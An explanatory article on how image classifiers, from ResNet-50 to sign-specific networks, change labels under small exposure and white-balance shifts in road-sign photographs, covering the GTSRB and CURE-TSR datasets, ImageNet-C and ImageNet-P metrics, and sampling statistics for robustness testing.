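# Sensitivity of image classifiers to small natural colour changes in photographs of road signs

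## How a classifier labels a road-sign photograph, and what a colour change does to it

An image classifier is a program that takes a photograph and returns one label from a fixed list. Most current classifiers are neural networks, which learn the link between pixels and labels from large numbers of examples. If a photograph of a stop sign is made slightly darker or warmer in tint, the classifier may return a different label, even though a person would read the same sign in both versions. This is called a label change. A natural colour change is any shift in brightness, tint or saturation that daylight, weather or a camera could produce and that leaves the sign readable.

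No published study appears to have applied many small colour changes to photographs of road scenes and recorded how off-the-shelf classifiers respond. The evidence comes from related studies of purpose-built sign classifiers, general photographs, mathematical bounds and cars in traffic, each of which covers only part of the question.

### From pixel values to a top label

A digital colour photograph is a grid of pixels, each holding three numbers for red, green and blue, usually between 0 and 255. Suppose a car's camera takes a photograph 1,360 pixels wide and 1,024 high with a stop sign at the roadside, to be labelled by ResNet-50, a 2015 network still commonly used as a reference point. The software library PyTorch distributes a widely used copy of the network. Under PyTorch's instructions, the software shrinks the picture until its shorter side is 256 pixels and cuts out the central square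 of 224 by 224. It then rescales all values to run from 0 to 1, subtracts a fixed average from each colour channel (0.485 for red, 0.456 for green, 0.406 for blue) and divides by a fixed spread (0.229, 0.224 and 0.225 respectively). Other networks need different preparation steps, and there is no standard method, according to PyTorch.

The network itself has about 25.6 million learned numbers. Its layers of filters reduce the prepared picture to a list of 2,048 features, and the last layer forms 1,000 different weighted sums of those features, one for each label. These sums are the scores, and the label with the highest score is the top label. To turn scores into something that looks like probabilities, programmers apply the softmax function, which raises *e* to the power of each score and divides by the total:

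$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the score of label *i* and $p_i$ is its share. Softmax keeps the labels in the same order, so the top label is the same with or without it. The shares depend only on the differences between scores, so if a brighter picture raised all 1,000 scores by the same amount, the shares would not change.

In an invented example, a photograph scores 6.0 for "street sign" and 5.7 for "traffic light", with every other label far lower. The margin, the gap between the highest and second-highest scores, is 0.3, and softmax gives the two labels about 57 and 43 per cent. After a slight tint, the scores are 5.8 and 5.9, the shares are 47.5 and 52.5 per cent, and the top label is "traffic light". Each score moved by only 0.2, but they moved in opposite directions, so the gap between them shifted by 0.4, more than the original margin. If every score moves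 by less than half the margin, the label stays the same. With a margin of 5, the same shifts would not have changed the label, so the number of label changes in a set of photographs depends on how many start close to a tie as well as on how strongly the network reacts to colour.

Preparation also affects how much of a colour change reaches the network. ResNet-50 uses fixed averages and spreads, so a darker photograph is still darker after preparation. In *CURE-TSR*, a test of sign recognition under simulated bad conditions, Temel, Kwon and colleagues (2017) instead included a step that divides each picture by its own overall magnitude. If every pixel value falls by a third, so does the magnitude, and the division cancels the change. Darkening lowered their classifiers' accuracy by a few percentage points at most, which they attribute to this preparation. However, dividing by a single number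 cannot undo a tint, which scales the three channels by different amounts, or restore detail that the camera never recorded.

### Two vocabularies, and two kinds of picture

What a label change means depends on the list of labels. A pretrained classifier is a network already trained on a large general image collection, which others use without further training. The collection is usually the 2012 competition subset of ImageNet, which has 1,281,167 training photographs in 1,000 classes, according to Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for ImageNet*. The list separates the Norfolk terrier from the Norwich terrier but has only one entry, "street sign", for every kind of road sign. "Traffic light" and "pole" are separate entries, but there is no "stop sign" or "speed limit". This is because the organisers chose categories so that none contains another and ignored any finer subdivisions, as *ImageNet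 Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) explains. A pretrained classifier therefore cannot label a stop sign as a yield sign. When its label changes, it changes from "street sign" to some other object, or between two other objects. Each ImageNet photograph also has only one true label, which does not suit a road scene containing a sign, a traffic light and three cars.

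A sign classifier is a network trained only to tell types of road sign apart. Many are trained on the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark (GTSRB), which Stallkamp, Schlipsing and colleagues describe in *Man vs. Computer*. They recorded about ten hours of video while driving on German roads in daytime in March, October and November 2010, and extracted 51,840 small pictures of more than 1,700 physical signs in 43 types. Each picture shows one sign with a border of about 10 per cent around it, and the training set has 30 pictures of each physical sign, according to the Institut für Neuroinformatik, the Bochum group that hosts the data. The American counterpart is UC San Diego's *LISA Traffic Sign Dataset*, which has 7,855 marked signs of 47 US types on 6,610 video frames. The frames come from several cameras and some are in greyscale, which makes the dataset an inconsistent basis for studying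 colour.

On such data the task is close to solved under ordinary conditions. In the 2011 competition on GTSRB, a committee of neural networks labelled 99.46 per cent of the test pictures correctly, compared with an average of 98.84 per cent for 32 people and 99.22 per cent for the best of them. The Institut für Neuroinformatik leaderboard lists a later network at 99.71 per cent. One competitor used only greyscale and still reached 98.31 per cent, so most of these signs can be identified without colour. A sign classifier can output "traffic light" or "no sign here" only if someone adds such a class. Otherwise, its label can only change from one sign type to another, such as from one speed limit to the next. That error would matter more to a driver than a pretrained classifier's change from "street sign" to "pole".

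A classifier may be given a whole road scene or a picture cropped to the sign, and the sign takes up much less of the input in a whole scene. The GTSRB camera recorded frames of 1,360 by 1,024 pixels, and the largest sign in the set measures 222 by 193. ResNet-50's preparation shrinks such a frame to a quarter of its width and height, which leaves the largest sign about 55 pixels wide and covering some 5 per cent of the network's input. A more typical sign, 40 pixels wide in the frame, ends up 10 pixels wide. The central crop also discards about a third of the frame's width, half of it on each side, where roadside signs tend to stand as the car approaches. Most of the pixels that a tint alters in a whole scene therefore belong to road, sky and trees, and the label may change for reasons unrelated to the sign. In a cropped picture the sign fills most of the view, so the classifier has little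 else to respond to. Findings from one kind of picture need further evidence before they can be applied to the other.

### Exposure, white balance, and a warm tint on one pixel

Exposure is the amount of light that reaches the camera's sensor for one picture. Photographers measure it in stops, and each extra stop doubles the light. An automatic camera sets exposure from the brightness of the scene, so the same sign can come out dark against a bright sky and pale against woodland. Cameras store values on a compressed scale, so doubling the light raises a mid-range stored value by roughly 37 per cent. One extra stop would raise a red channel from 200 to about 274, but the scale ends at 255, so the camera records 255. Once a channel reaches 255, more light raises only the other channels, so strong colours shift towards white.

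The winning committee of networks on GTSRB made few errors, but Stallkamp and colleagues found that more than 15 per cent of them came from one physical sign, the yellow and white diamond that marks a priority road. The committee failed on half of the pictures of that sign, those so overexposed that the yellow centre had mostly gone. People generally have no trouble with this sign type, because no other has its shape. This example involves only one sign and an old network, and the overexposure was severe, but ordinary daylight and an automatic camera caused it.

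White balance is the camera's correction for the colour of the light. Low sun is reddish and open shade is bluish, so the camera multiplies each colour channel by its own factor, called a gain, to make grey objects come out grey. If the gains are wrong for the light, the whole picture takes on a tint. A mild warm tint might multiply red by 1.1, leave green unchanged and multiply blue by 0.9. A red stop-sign pixel with the values (200, 40, 40) then becomes (220, 40, 36). Once prepared for ResNet-50, the pixel's values change from about (1.31, −1.34, −1.11) to (1.65, −1.34, −1.18). Multiplying the stored values is a common approximation, because the camera actually applies its gains to the raw light measurements before compressing them.

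Such a change is easier to describe in words with hue, saturation and value (HSV) than with red, green and blue values. *Semantic Adversarial Examples* (Hosseini and Poovendran, 2018) defines hue as the position on the colour wheel, from red through yellow, green and blue back to red, and saturation as colourfulness, with 0 for grey. Value is the largest of the red, green and blue values. The table shows how the warm tint changes the sign's red and its white lettering.

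| | Red of the sign | White of the lettering |
|---|---|---|
| Stored values before | 200, 40, 40 | 220, 220, 220 |
| Stored values after | 220, 40, 36 | 242, 220, 198 |
| Hue | 0° to about 1° | none to 30° (orange) |
| Saturation | 0.80 to 0.84 | 0 to 0.18 |
| Value | 0.78 to 0.86 | 0.86 to 0.95 |
| Largest change in a channel | 20 levels | 22 levels |
| CIEDE2000 difference | about 4.5 | about 11 |

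A warm tint hardly changes the hue of a sign's red areas and mostly makes them brighter, while the white areas turn faintly orange. The same operation on the colour channels therefore changes HSV values differently depending on the original colour, so a test that shifts every hue by a fixed angle does not imitate any ordinary lighting.

### What "small" and "natural" can mean

The last two rows of the table give two measures of the same change. The simpler one, pixel difference, is either the largest change in any channel or the combined length of all the changes. Most research on deliberately deceptive images uses it, usually with a limit of a few levels out of 255, so a tint of 20 levels is large by that standard. Pixel difference also doesn't account for how people see colour. The red and the white moved by almost the same number of levels, but the change in the white is far more noticeable.

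CIEDE2000, a formula from the International Commission on Illumination, is designed to correct for this. It converts colours to a scale of lightness and two colour axes, then weights differences in lightness, colourfulness and hue according to how well people tell colours apart in experiments. A difference of about 1 is the smallest that an observer notices between two patches side by side. Both pixels in the example change by more than that, so a careful viewer comparing the two photographs would notice the tint. However, the formula compares patches of uniform colour and does not measure whether a sign remains legible.

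What remains is human judgement of the content. Hosseini and Poovendran write it as a pair of conditions on the altered picture $x^*$, with $\Omega$ for the human observer and $F$ for the classifier:

$$\Omega(x^*) = \Omega(x) \quad\text{and}\quad F(x^*) \neq F(x)$$

A classifier can be called sensitive to a colour change when a person gives both versions of a photograph the same label and the classifier does not. This definition is the closest to the question about road signs, but applying it takes a lot of work, since someone has to look at the pictures. People also misread about one in a hundred unaltered cropped signs in the GTSRB experiment, so a claim that a sign "stays readable" needs a check on the particular picture.

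A natural colour change to a road sign must have a plausible physical cause as well as leave human judgement unchanged. Hosseini and Poovendran worked with CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny pictures of animals and vehicles, and drew hue shifts from the entire colour wheel. A person still recognises a purple frog. A stop sign turned blue by the same method keeps its shape and its word, but no weather or camera fault would produce that colour, and colour is part of a road sign's message. Requiring a physical cause therefore excludes many colour experiments that otherwise look relevant.

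### Three definitions of robustness

"Robust" has at least three meanings in this literature, and a classifier can do well on one and badly on another. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019), which introduced the ImageNet-C and ImageNet-P benchmarks, presents these meanings together. In its notation, *f* is the classifier, *x* is a photograph with true label *y*, and $\mathcal{D}$ is the population of photographs.

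Corruption robustness is average accuracy under a set *C* of common alterations such as fog, noise or a change of brightness, ideally weighted by how often each occurs in the world:

$$\mathbb{E}_{c\sim C}\big[\,\mathbb{P}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big(f(c(x))=y\big)\big]$$

Perturbation robustness is consistency. It drops the true label and compares the answer for a slightly altered photograph with the answer for the original, over a set $\mathcal{E}$ of minor changes:

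$$\mathbb{E}_{\varepsilon\sim\mathcal{E}}\big[\,\mathbb{P}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big(f(\varepsilon(x))=f(x)\big)\big]$$

The flip probability, which compares neighbouring pictures in a sequence, is a practical estimate of how often this consistency fails.

Adversarial robustness is accuracy in the worst case. An adversary may add any pattern $\delta$ to the pixels, provided that its size stays under a budget *b*:

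$$\min_{\|\delta\|_p<b}\ \mathbb{P}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big(f(x+\delta)=y\big)$$

Read literally, this formula describes a search for one pattern that does the most harm across all photographs. In practice, attackers usually search separately for each photograph, which does more harm.

Suppose a classifier correctly labels a photograph "street sign" and gives the same label to 97 of 100 mildly tinted versions. Its average accuracy and its consistency on the tinted versions are both 97 per cent, but its worst-case accuracy is zero because it mislabels at least one of them. If it labels another photograph of a sign "traffic light" both with and without the tints, it is 100 per cent consistent on that photograph but never accurate. A label change as defined above is a failure of consistency, and it also lowers accuracy only if the original label was right.

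The formula's additive pattern may change every pixel independently, which no lamp or camera does, so a worst-case colour change needs a different limit. It is found by searching over a few settings, such as the three channel gains, within a plausible range. This search has far less freedom than pixel noise, but it can change pixel values much more, as the red and white of the stop sign show. A single misclassified tint among the 100 samples proves that the classifier can fail, but classifying all 100 correctly does not rule out failure at the settings in between.

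## Measuring misclassification over many colour changes

Before counting label changes, a tester must choose which altered versions of each photograph to make. The usual options are a fixed grid of settings, random draws from a range, and a gradual sequence. The same classifier can look steady or unsteady depending on this choice and on how the tester scores the results.

### Grids, random draws and sequences

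A fixed grid applies the same settings to every photograph, for example 80, 90, 110 and 120 per cent of the original brightness. It shows how errors grow as the change gets stronger, and comparisons between classifiers are fair because all of them are tested on identical pictures. However, it misses any failures between the grid points. The number of versions also grows quickly, since eleven settings for each of three channel gains make 1,331 versions of one photograph. The average error rate over a grid estimates how often a classifier would fail on the road only if the chosen settings occur there equally often.

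Random draws are better suited to measuring how often failures happen. The tester states a range and a distribution, draws settings from that distribution and counts the failures. *A Novel Fractional-Order Accelerated Gradient Descent Method for Nonlinear Optimization* (2026), which concerns the recognition of body postures, multiplies the brightness of each test picture by a factor drawn evenly between 0.85 and 1.15 and reports the share of labels that change. Real daylight is not spread evenly between two limits, so such a rate describes the chosen range and may differ from the rate on an actual drive.

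In a gradual sequence, each picture differs slightly in colour from the one before, as successive video frames do when a cloud passes or the camera adjusts. The sequence shows whether the classifier's label stays the same from one frame to the next, which matters for a car whose camera records the same sign in dozens of frames.

### Five scores for one photograph

In an invented example, a tester brightens a photograph of a street sign in ten equal steps, which makes eleven pictures including the original. The classifier labels them S S S S T S S T T T T, where S is "street sign", the correct label, and T is "traffic light".

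| Measure | What the tester counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Correct labels among all pictures | 6/11, or 55% |
| Consecutive flips | Neighbouring pairs with different labels | 3/10, or 30% |
| Disagreement with the first picture | Later pictures whose label differs from the original's | 5/10, or 50% |
| Instability | Whether the scene is right at least once and wrong at least once | Unstable |
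| Worst-case accuracy | Whether every version is right | 0 |

Accuracy does not depend on the order of the labels. It would still be 6/11 if all six S labels came first, with only one flip, or if S and T alternated, with ten. The number of flips also does not show how many labels are wrong, since the last four pictures are all misclassified but add only one flip, at the switch from S to T, because the classifier labels all four T.

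The flip probability also depends on the size of the steps. If the tester divides each step into ten and the label still changes at only three brightness levels, the flip probability falls from 3/10 to 3/100, although the classifier is the same. Accuracy and disagreement with the first picture would hardly change. Flip probabilities from two tests are therefore comparable only if the steps are the same size.

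Instability, which a study of phone cameras introduced, and worst-case accuracy both give each photograph a yes-or-no result, so the single T in fifth place would have been enough to determine the result on either measure. A classifier looks worse on both measures as the number of versions grows. If each version had an independent 1 per cent chance of failure, about 10 per cent of photographs would fail at least once in 10 versions, and 63 per cent would do so in 100.

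The gap is large in real data too. In *Same Answer, Different Representations*, Wani, Suglia and colleagues (2026) tested a vision-language model, a program that answers written questions about pictures. They shifted, cropped, scaled and rotated the pictures and laid text over them, but did not change the colours. The answer changed for 7.9 per cent of the altered pictures, while 37.6 per cent of the original pictures had at least one altered version for which the answer changed.

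### ImageNet-C and corruption error

Hendrycks and Dietterich built ImageNet-C by applying a fixed set of 15 corruptions, each at five severity levels, to ImageNet's validation pictures, and asked researchers not to train on the results. The corruptions are grouped into noise, blur, weather (which includes brightness) and digital effects. Saturation is one of four extra corruptions that do not count towards the main score, and there is no tint or white-balance error. The severity levels run "from negligible to pulverizing", so an average over all five includes changes well beyond a small natural colour change.

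Some corruptions are much harder than others, so the benchmark divides each classifier's errors by those of AlexNet, a 2012 network that later ones easily outperform. If $E_{s,c}^{f}$ is the share of pictures that classifier *f* gets wrong under corruption *c* at severity *s*, the corruption error is

$$CE_c^f = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}^{f}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}^{\text{AlexNet}}}$$

Researchers usually multiply this ratio by 100 and call the average over the 15 kinds of corruption the mean corruption error. AlexNet scores 100 by definition. For brightness, ResNet-50 scored 57 in 2019, meaning that its average error was 57 per cent of AlexNet's. AlexNet's average error under brightness changes was 56.5 per cent, so ResNet-50 mislabelled about 32 per cent of the pictures.

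Brightness did not cause all of those errors, because AlexNet already mislabelled 43.5 per cent of the unaltered pictures and ResNet-50 mislabelled 23.9 per cent. Brightness changes raised AlexNet's error by 13 percentage points and ResNet-50's by about 8. The relative corruption error is a network's increase in error as a percentage of AlexNet's increase. ResNet-50 scored 62 for brightness but averaged 105 over all 15 corruptions. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that robustness in itself had barely changed between the two networks, but brightness was the clearest exception.

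*uTHCD-C* (2026), a benchmark of handwritten Tamil characters, divides by the errors of a different reference network, VGG16-BN. So its best score, 0.75, cannot be compared with an ImageNet-C score of 75, although both are called "mean corruption error".

### ImageNet-P, flip probability and the top five labels

ImageNet-P uses gradual sequences. It has ten kinds of change, including brightness, and each turns a validation picture into a sequence of more than 30 frames. In a brightness sequence every frame is a slight alteration of the one before. Let $k_i$ be the number of neighbouring pairs in sequence *i* whose top labels differ. Over *m* sequences of *n* frames each, the flip probability of classifier *f* under change *p* is

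$$FP_p^f = \frac{k_1 + k_2 + \dots + k_m}{m(n-1)}$$

The invented example has one sequence of eleven frames and three flips, so the formula gives 3/10. For noise, where the frames have no natural order, the benchmark compares each frame with the original instead, as in the 5/10. The flip rate divides the result by AlexNet's:

$$FR_p^f = \frac{FP_p^f}{FP_p^{\text{AlexNet}}}$$

AlexNet's flip probability was 4.89 per cent for brightness, the lowest of the ten kinds of change, and 23.53 per cent for scale. ResNet-50 had a brightness flip rate of 62 on a scale where AlexNet is 100, so its flip probability was about 3.0 per cent. Over 30 steps, that is an average of 0.9 label changes per photograph. Some photographs may have changed label several times and others never, so the average does not show how many were affected.

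A second measure, the top-5 distance, follows the five highest-scoring labels. Let $\sigma(i)$ be the new place of the label that previously held place *i*. The distance between two rankings is

$$d = \sum_{i=1}^{5} \big|\, i - \min\{\sigma(i),\, 6\} \,\big|$$

The distance adds up how many places the labels have moved and treats every place below fifth as sixth, so a label that has left the top five adds nothing more by falling further. Swapping first and second place gives a distance of 2, swapping fifth and sixth gives 1, and reversing the whole top five gives 12. If S and T swapped the top two places at each flip in the invented sequence and nothing else moved, the average distance would be 6/10. The benchmark again divides the average by AlexNet's, which was 1.19 for brightness.

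The table gives the brightness results for five of the networks that Hendrycks and Dietterich tested. Each value in the two percentage columns for brightness is a relative score multiplied by AlexNet's figure.

| Network | Error, unaltered | Corruption error | Error, brightness | Flip rate | Flip probability | Top-5 distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5% | 100 | 56.5% | 100 | 4.9% | 100 |
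| SqueezeNet | 41.8% | 97 | about 55% | 110 | about 5.4% | 112 |
| ResNet-18 | 30.2% | 69 | about 39% | 78 | about 3.8% | 92 |
| VGG-19 | 27.6% | 68 | about 38% | 74 | about 3.6% | 86 |
| ResNet-50 | 23.9% | 57 | about 32% | 62 | about 3.0% | 84 |

Under brightness changes, SqueezeNet made slightly fewer errors than AlexNet but its top label flipped more often, so a more accurate model can be less steady. The top-5 distance also improved less than the other scores. ResNet-50's average distance was about 1.0 per step. Even if every flip had reversed the whole top five, flips would account for only about 0.36 of that, so most of the reordering probably happened while the top label stayed the same.

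### Later results on the same measures

Hendrycks and Dietterich also found that a defence against adversarial patterns made labels change less often under ordinary image changes. The method, adversarial logit pairing, trains a network to give similar scores to a picture and to an adversarially altered copy of it. Although other researchers had already broken it as a defence, training a ResNet-50 this way lowered its mean flip probability by 41 per cent on a smaller version of ImageNet-P. That figure is an average over all kinds of change, not brightness alone.

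Later work suggests that adversarial training may help much less with brightness changes. In *NoisyMix*, Erichson, Lim and colleagues (2022) tested a ResNet-50 trained on adversarial examples by a different method. Its mean flip rate was 33.3, compared with 58.0 for the ordinary network, but its flip rate for brightness was 60.6, compared with 61.9. It was also less accurate on unaltered pictures, at 63.9 per cent compared with 76.1. Training on blended and distorted copies of pictures worked better. This method, called AugMix, lowered the brightness flip rate to 46.1, and NoisyMix, which adds noise, lowered it to 34.1, or a flip probability of about 1.7 per cent. Some of the distortions used in training, such as automatic contrast adjustment, also alter brightness, which may explain part of the gain.

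More training data also helped. Orhan (2019), in *Robustness properties of Facebook's ResNeXt WSL models*, compared two networks of identical design, one trained on about a billion Instagram pictures before ImageNet. The extra pictures lowered the mean corruption error from 66.6 to 51.7 and the mean flip rate from 46.1 to 38.8. The largest network trained on them had a mean corruption error of 45.7 and a mean flip rate of 27.8.

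Progress since 2019 has depended on the network. In *Optimizing Data Augmentation through Bayesian Model Selection* (2025), a ResNet-50 with improved training mislabelled 31 per cent of the brightness pictures, about the same as in 2019. It mislabelled about 21 per cent of unaltered pictures, so the brightness changes added some 10 points to its error. *NEO* (2025) reports results for vision transformers, a newer type of network that processes a picture as a grid of patches. A small one mislabelled 29.6 per cent of the brightness pictures and a large one 19.8 per cent. The comparison with ResNet-50 is rough, because papers of this kind often use only the highest severity level, which is harder than the average of all five.

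*DINOv3* (2025) reports an overall ImageNet-C score of 19.6 for a network with 7 billion parameters, trained on unlabelled pictures, with a simple classifier trained on top. Whether or not that score is relative to AlexNet, it implies an average error of at most about 20 per cent, compared with about 61 per cent for the ordinary ResNet-50 in Erichson and colleagues' tests. Large recent networks are clearly more accurate on corrupted pictures, but none of these 2025 results includes a flip probability for brightness.

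*Looks the Same, Answers Differently* (2026) reports that the vision-language model Qwen3-VL-8B changed its answers to multi-step reasoning questions in 42.7 per cent of cases under exposure changes and 44.3 per cent under white-balance changes. On questions about robot scenes, the figure for exposure was 19.1 per cent. The rate on the reasoning questions was almost the same under JPEG compression, at 43.6 per cent, so the difficulty of the questions may matter more than colour. The figures come from pictures assembled to test a method of correcting changed answers, and they may not carry over to ordinary photographs.

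### Photographs that were wrong at the start

If a slight tint changes the classifier's label for a photograph of a road sign from "traffic light" to "street sign", the prediction has flipped and become correct. When roughly equal numbers of photographs flip from wrong to right and from right to wrong, accuracy stays flat and does not show how many predictions flipped.

*GUI-Perturbed* (2026) contains a clear case, from models that locate items on a computer screen. Changing the screen's visual style flipped 698 of 4,680 predictions (14.9 per cent), 378 from right to wrong and 320 from wrong to right, so the net change in accuracy was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Wani and colleagues found a similar balance when they shifted pictures sideways or up and down, with 694 answers becoming wrong and 618 becoming right.

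The balance between harmful and helpful flips depends on how strong the change is. *VLM-RobustBench* (2026) reports both kinds for vision-language models. On one set of questions, mild alterations turned 1.79 per cent of answers from right to wrong and 1.05 per cent from wrong to right. For strong alterations, the figures were 6.33 and 1.78 per cent. Small colour changes belong at the mild end, where accuracy is most likely to miss flips because a larger share of them cancel out. In the same benchmark, changes to light and colour flipped fewer answers than spatial changes did.

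ImageNet-P's flip probability combines all these cases. It includes the 24 per cent of unaltered pictures that ResNet-50 misclassified, and it counts changes from one wrong label to another, which do not affect accuracy. A test on road scenes should therefore report the share of initially correct classifications that became wrong separately from what happened to the photographs that were misclassified from the start. The second group could be large for a pretrained classifier, because the sign takes up little of the picture.

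Label stability is also a poor guide to whether a label is right. In *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, Kalita and Singh (2026) applied six mild changes, including a brightness change, and measured how often the label stayed the same. In models trained on retinal scans, many wrong labels were stable. On unaltered data, a score that combined label stability with changes in confidence was worse at detecting errors than the highest softmax value alone, which needs only one run of the network.

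### Sampling error within and across photographs

Suppose a tester draws 100 random tints for one photograph and the classifier labels all of them correctly. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of this is $(1-p)^{100}$. This equals 5 per cent when *p* is about 3 per cent, so at 95 per cent confidence the test rules out only failure rates above that. With 1,000 draws, all labelled correctly, the limit falls to about 0.3 per cent. The calculation requires independent draws from a stated range, so it does not apply to 100 frames of a brightness sequence, where neighbouring frames are nearly identical.

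The 3 per cent limit also applies only to that one photograph. Another may start much closer to a tie between two labels, and testing more tints of the first will not reveal this. If 50 photographs have 100 tinted versions each, and 5 photographs are misclassified in every version while the other 45 never are, the failure rate is 10 per cent. Because all versions of a photograph give the same result, there are only 50 independent results, and the margin of error is about 8 percentage points. Treating the 5,000 labels as independent would wrongly give a margin of about 0.8 points.

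Most real cases lie between these extremes. For *N* photographs with *M* versions each, statisticians approximate the number of independent results as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{NM}{1+(M-1)\rho}$$

where $\rho$ measures how alike the results within one photograph are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. If $\rho$ is 0.5, the 5,000 labels are worth about 99 independent ones. Beyond a modest number of versions, the tester gains far more precision from new photographs than from new tints.

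The bootstrap is a practical remedy. The tester draws 50 photographs at random from the original 50, with repeats allowed, keeps all the versions of each photograph together, and recalculates the failure rate. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95 per cent of the results form a confidence interval. If several photographs show the same physical sign, as in GTSRB, they should also be kept together when resampling. To compare two classifiers, the tester applies the same resampling to the difference between their failure rates, because both labelled the same photographs.

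Published intervals need checking to see what they cover. *NEO* reports 70.4 per cent for the small transformer, plus or minus 0.6 points, on 512 pictures. A single random set of 512 pictures would give about 4 points either way, so the narrower figure presumably averages over repeated draws.

Kalita and Singh propose a method for extending results to unaltered photographs. The tester applies the mild changes to each photograph in a calibration set and records the largest resulting shift in its scores, scaled so that a label can change only if the photograph's margin is no larger than the shift. A new photograph passes if its margin exceeds a threshold, which is the 95th smallest of these shifts for 99 calibration photographs and a 5 per cent error limit. The chance that a new photograph passes and one of the changes still flips its label is then at most 5 per cent. The calibration does not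 need correct labels, and the limit held in all 84 of their runs. However, the limit depends on the new photographs being taken in the same conditions as the calibration set, so a threshold set using photographs taken in summer daylight may be too low for winter dusk.

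## Controlled tests on classifiers trained for road signs

The most direct way to test whether colour affects a sign classifier is to alter one property of a photograph and leave the rest unchanged. CURE-TSR does this for exposure and for loss of colour. Temel and colleagues took 49 video sequences filmed on Belgian streets, altered them with Adobe After Effects, and cropped out the signs, which belong to 14 types such as stop, yield, no entry and speed limit. They trained seven classifiers on 7,292 unaltered crops, then tested them on 200,040 altered crops from sequences not used for training, with 3,334 crops for each of 12 conditions at each of five severity levels.

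Three of the conditions are relevant here: decolorisation (the gradual removal of colour), darkening and overexposure. The other nine are rain, snow, haze, shadow, a dirty lens, noise, two kinds of blur and video encoding errors. White-balance errors are not included, although the rain filter adds a bluish cast along with its drops.

The seven classifiers were simple even for 2017. Six used greyscale pixels, colour pixels or a histogram of oriented gradients (HoG), which records the directions of edges, and fed them to either a softmax classifier or a support vector machine, both standard methods. The seventh was a small neural network with two layers of filters, far simpler than the committee of networks that had won the GTSRB competition six years earlier.

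### How strong the alterations are

*Traffic Sign Detection under Challenging Conditions* (Temel, Chen and AlRegib, 2019) lists the filter settings. The five levels of darkening lower the exposure setting by 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9, and the five levels of overexposure raise it by the same amounts. The program measures exposure in stops, so level 1 halves or doubles the light and level 5 changes it by a factor of 512. The team chose the levels by eye. Level 1 is supposed to not affect how visible signs are, while level 5 makes small and distant signs nearly impossible to see.

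So only level 1 resembles a small natural colour change. Level 2 is already an eightfold change in light, an exposure error that most drivers' cameras would make only briefly, for example at the mouth of a tunnel.

The main results are for level 5, at the severe end of the scale. At that level, decolorisation lowered accuracy by at least 10 per cent for the methods based on colour pixels and on HoG, but hardly affected the greyscale methods. Overexposure lowered accuracy by at least 27 per cent for every method, and darkening lowered it by a few per cent at most.

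Temel and colleagues describe the decline in accuracy under overexposure as closer to a straight line than the decline under video-encoding errors, which reduced every method's accuracy by at least 30 per cent at level 1. If the decline under overexposure were exactly linear, the loss at level 1 would be a fifth of the loss at level 5, or about 5 per cent for a method that lost 27 per cent at level 5. This is a rough estimate from a verbal description, and the arithmetic of clipping suggests that the true loss from one extra stop could be smaller. The study also reports accuracy rather than label changes.

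### Why darkening cancels out and overexposure does not

A stop sign with red areas at (200, 40, 40) and white lettering at (220, 220, 220) shows the difference. On the compressed scale that cameras use, a change of *s* stops turns a stored value *v* into approximately

$$v' = \min\left(255,\ 2^{s/2.2}\,v\right)$$

The table applies this to the five levels, with negative *s* for darkening. The lettering has one number because its three channels stay equal.

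| Level | Stops | Red, darkened | White, darkened | Red, overexposed | White, overexposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 200, 40, 40 | 220 | 200, 40, 40 | 220 |
| 1 | 1 | 146, 29, 29 | 161 | 255, 55, 55 | 255 |
| 2 | 3 | 78, 16, 16 | 85 | 255, 103, 103 | 255 |
| 3 | 5 | 41, 8, 8 | 46 | 255, 193, 193 | 255 |
| 4 | 7 | 22, 4, 4 | 24 | 255, 255, 255 | 255 |
| 5 | 9 | 12, 2, 2 | 13 | 255, 255, 255 | 255 |

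The CURE-TSR classifiers divide each picture by its overall magnitude, which cancels the effect of darkening because darkening multiplies every value by the same factor. At darkening level 5, the sign looks black to a person, but its red channel is still six times as high as its green channel, compared with five times in the original. After the division, the two pictures differ only because of rounding.

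Overexposure also multiplies the pixel values, but any result above 255 is recorded as 255. By level 3 the red has become pink, and by level 4 it is exactly as white as the lettering, so the word "stop" is no longer visible. Later processing cannot recover the word, because many different original pictures would have produced the same white patch. At level 1 the red and the white still differ by 200 in the green and blue channels, so one extra stop of exposure should leave this particular sign easy to classify. The colours of a paler or already bright sign merge after a smaller increase in exposure.

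The result for darkening depends on dividing each picture by its magnitude, a preparation step that many classifiers lack, including ResNet-50, which uses fixed averages. It also depends on using good daytime pictures darkened in software. In real dusk the sensor collects less light, so random noise makes up a larger share of each pixel, and the division amplifies the noise together with the sign.

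The decolorisation filter assigns each colour a shade of grey, with a setting of 40 for both reds and greens, 60 for yellows and 20 for blues. The team stacked several layers of it to reach the higher levels. The shapes on the sign mostly survive, which may be why the reported minimum loss is much lower than for overexposure. HoG describes edges, and an edge between two colours disappears if both turn into the same grey, which could explain its decline. *Semantically Interpretable and Controllable Filter Sets* (2019) describes a related experiment on these pictures, in which the accuracy of a method restricted to edge filters stayed steady as colour was removed.

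### Sign detectors on whole road scenes

The CURE-TSR crops come from a larger video collection, CURE-TSD, which its makers used for an international student competition in 2017. Entrants had to find and name every sign in a full frame. *Challenging Environments for Traffic Sign Detection* (Temel, Alshawi and colleagues, 2019) describes 5,733 videos of 300 frames each, some filmed in Belgium and some made with a game engine. The winning system found 32 per cent of the signs (its recall), and 55 per cent of its detections were correct (its precision).

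That system, from a team called Neurons, first predicted which of the conditions a video had. For darkened, overexposed or decolorised videos, it then increased the contrast of the saturation and value channels and passed each frame to a network trained to locate signs under the predicted condition. A separate small network classified the signs.

Temel, Chen and AlRegib broke down the results of the two best systems on the Belgian videos by condition. The first, which matches the description of Neurons, had a recall of 0.29 on unaltered videos, 0.14 on darkened ones, 0.01 on overexposed ones and zero on decolorised ones. The other had a recall of only 0.07 on unaltered videos, but this stayed about the same under darkening and decolorisation and fell to 0.02 under overexposure. These figures do not show level 1 separately. Overexposure was among the most damaging conditions, as it was for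 the cropped signs.

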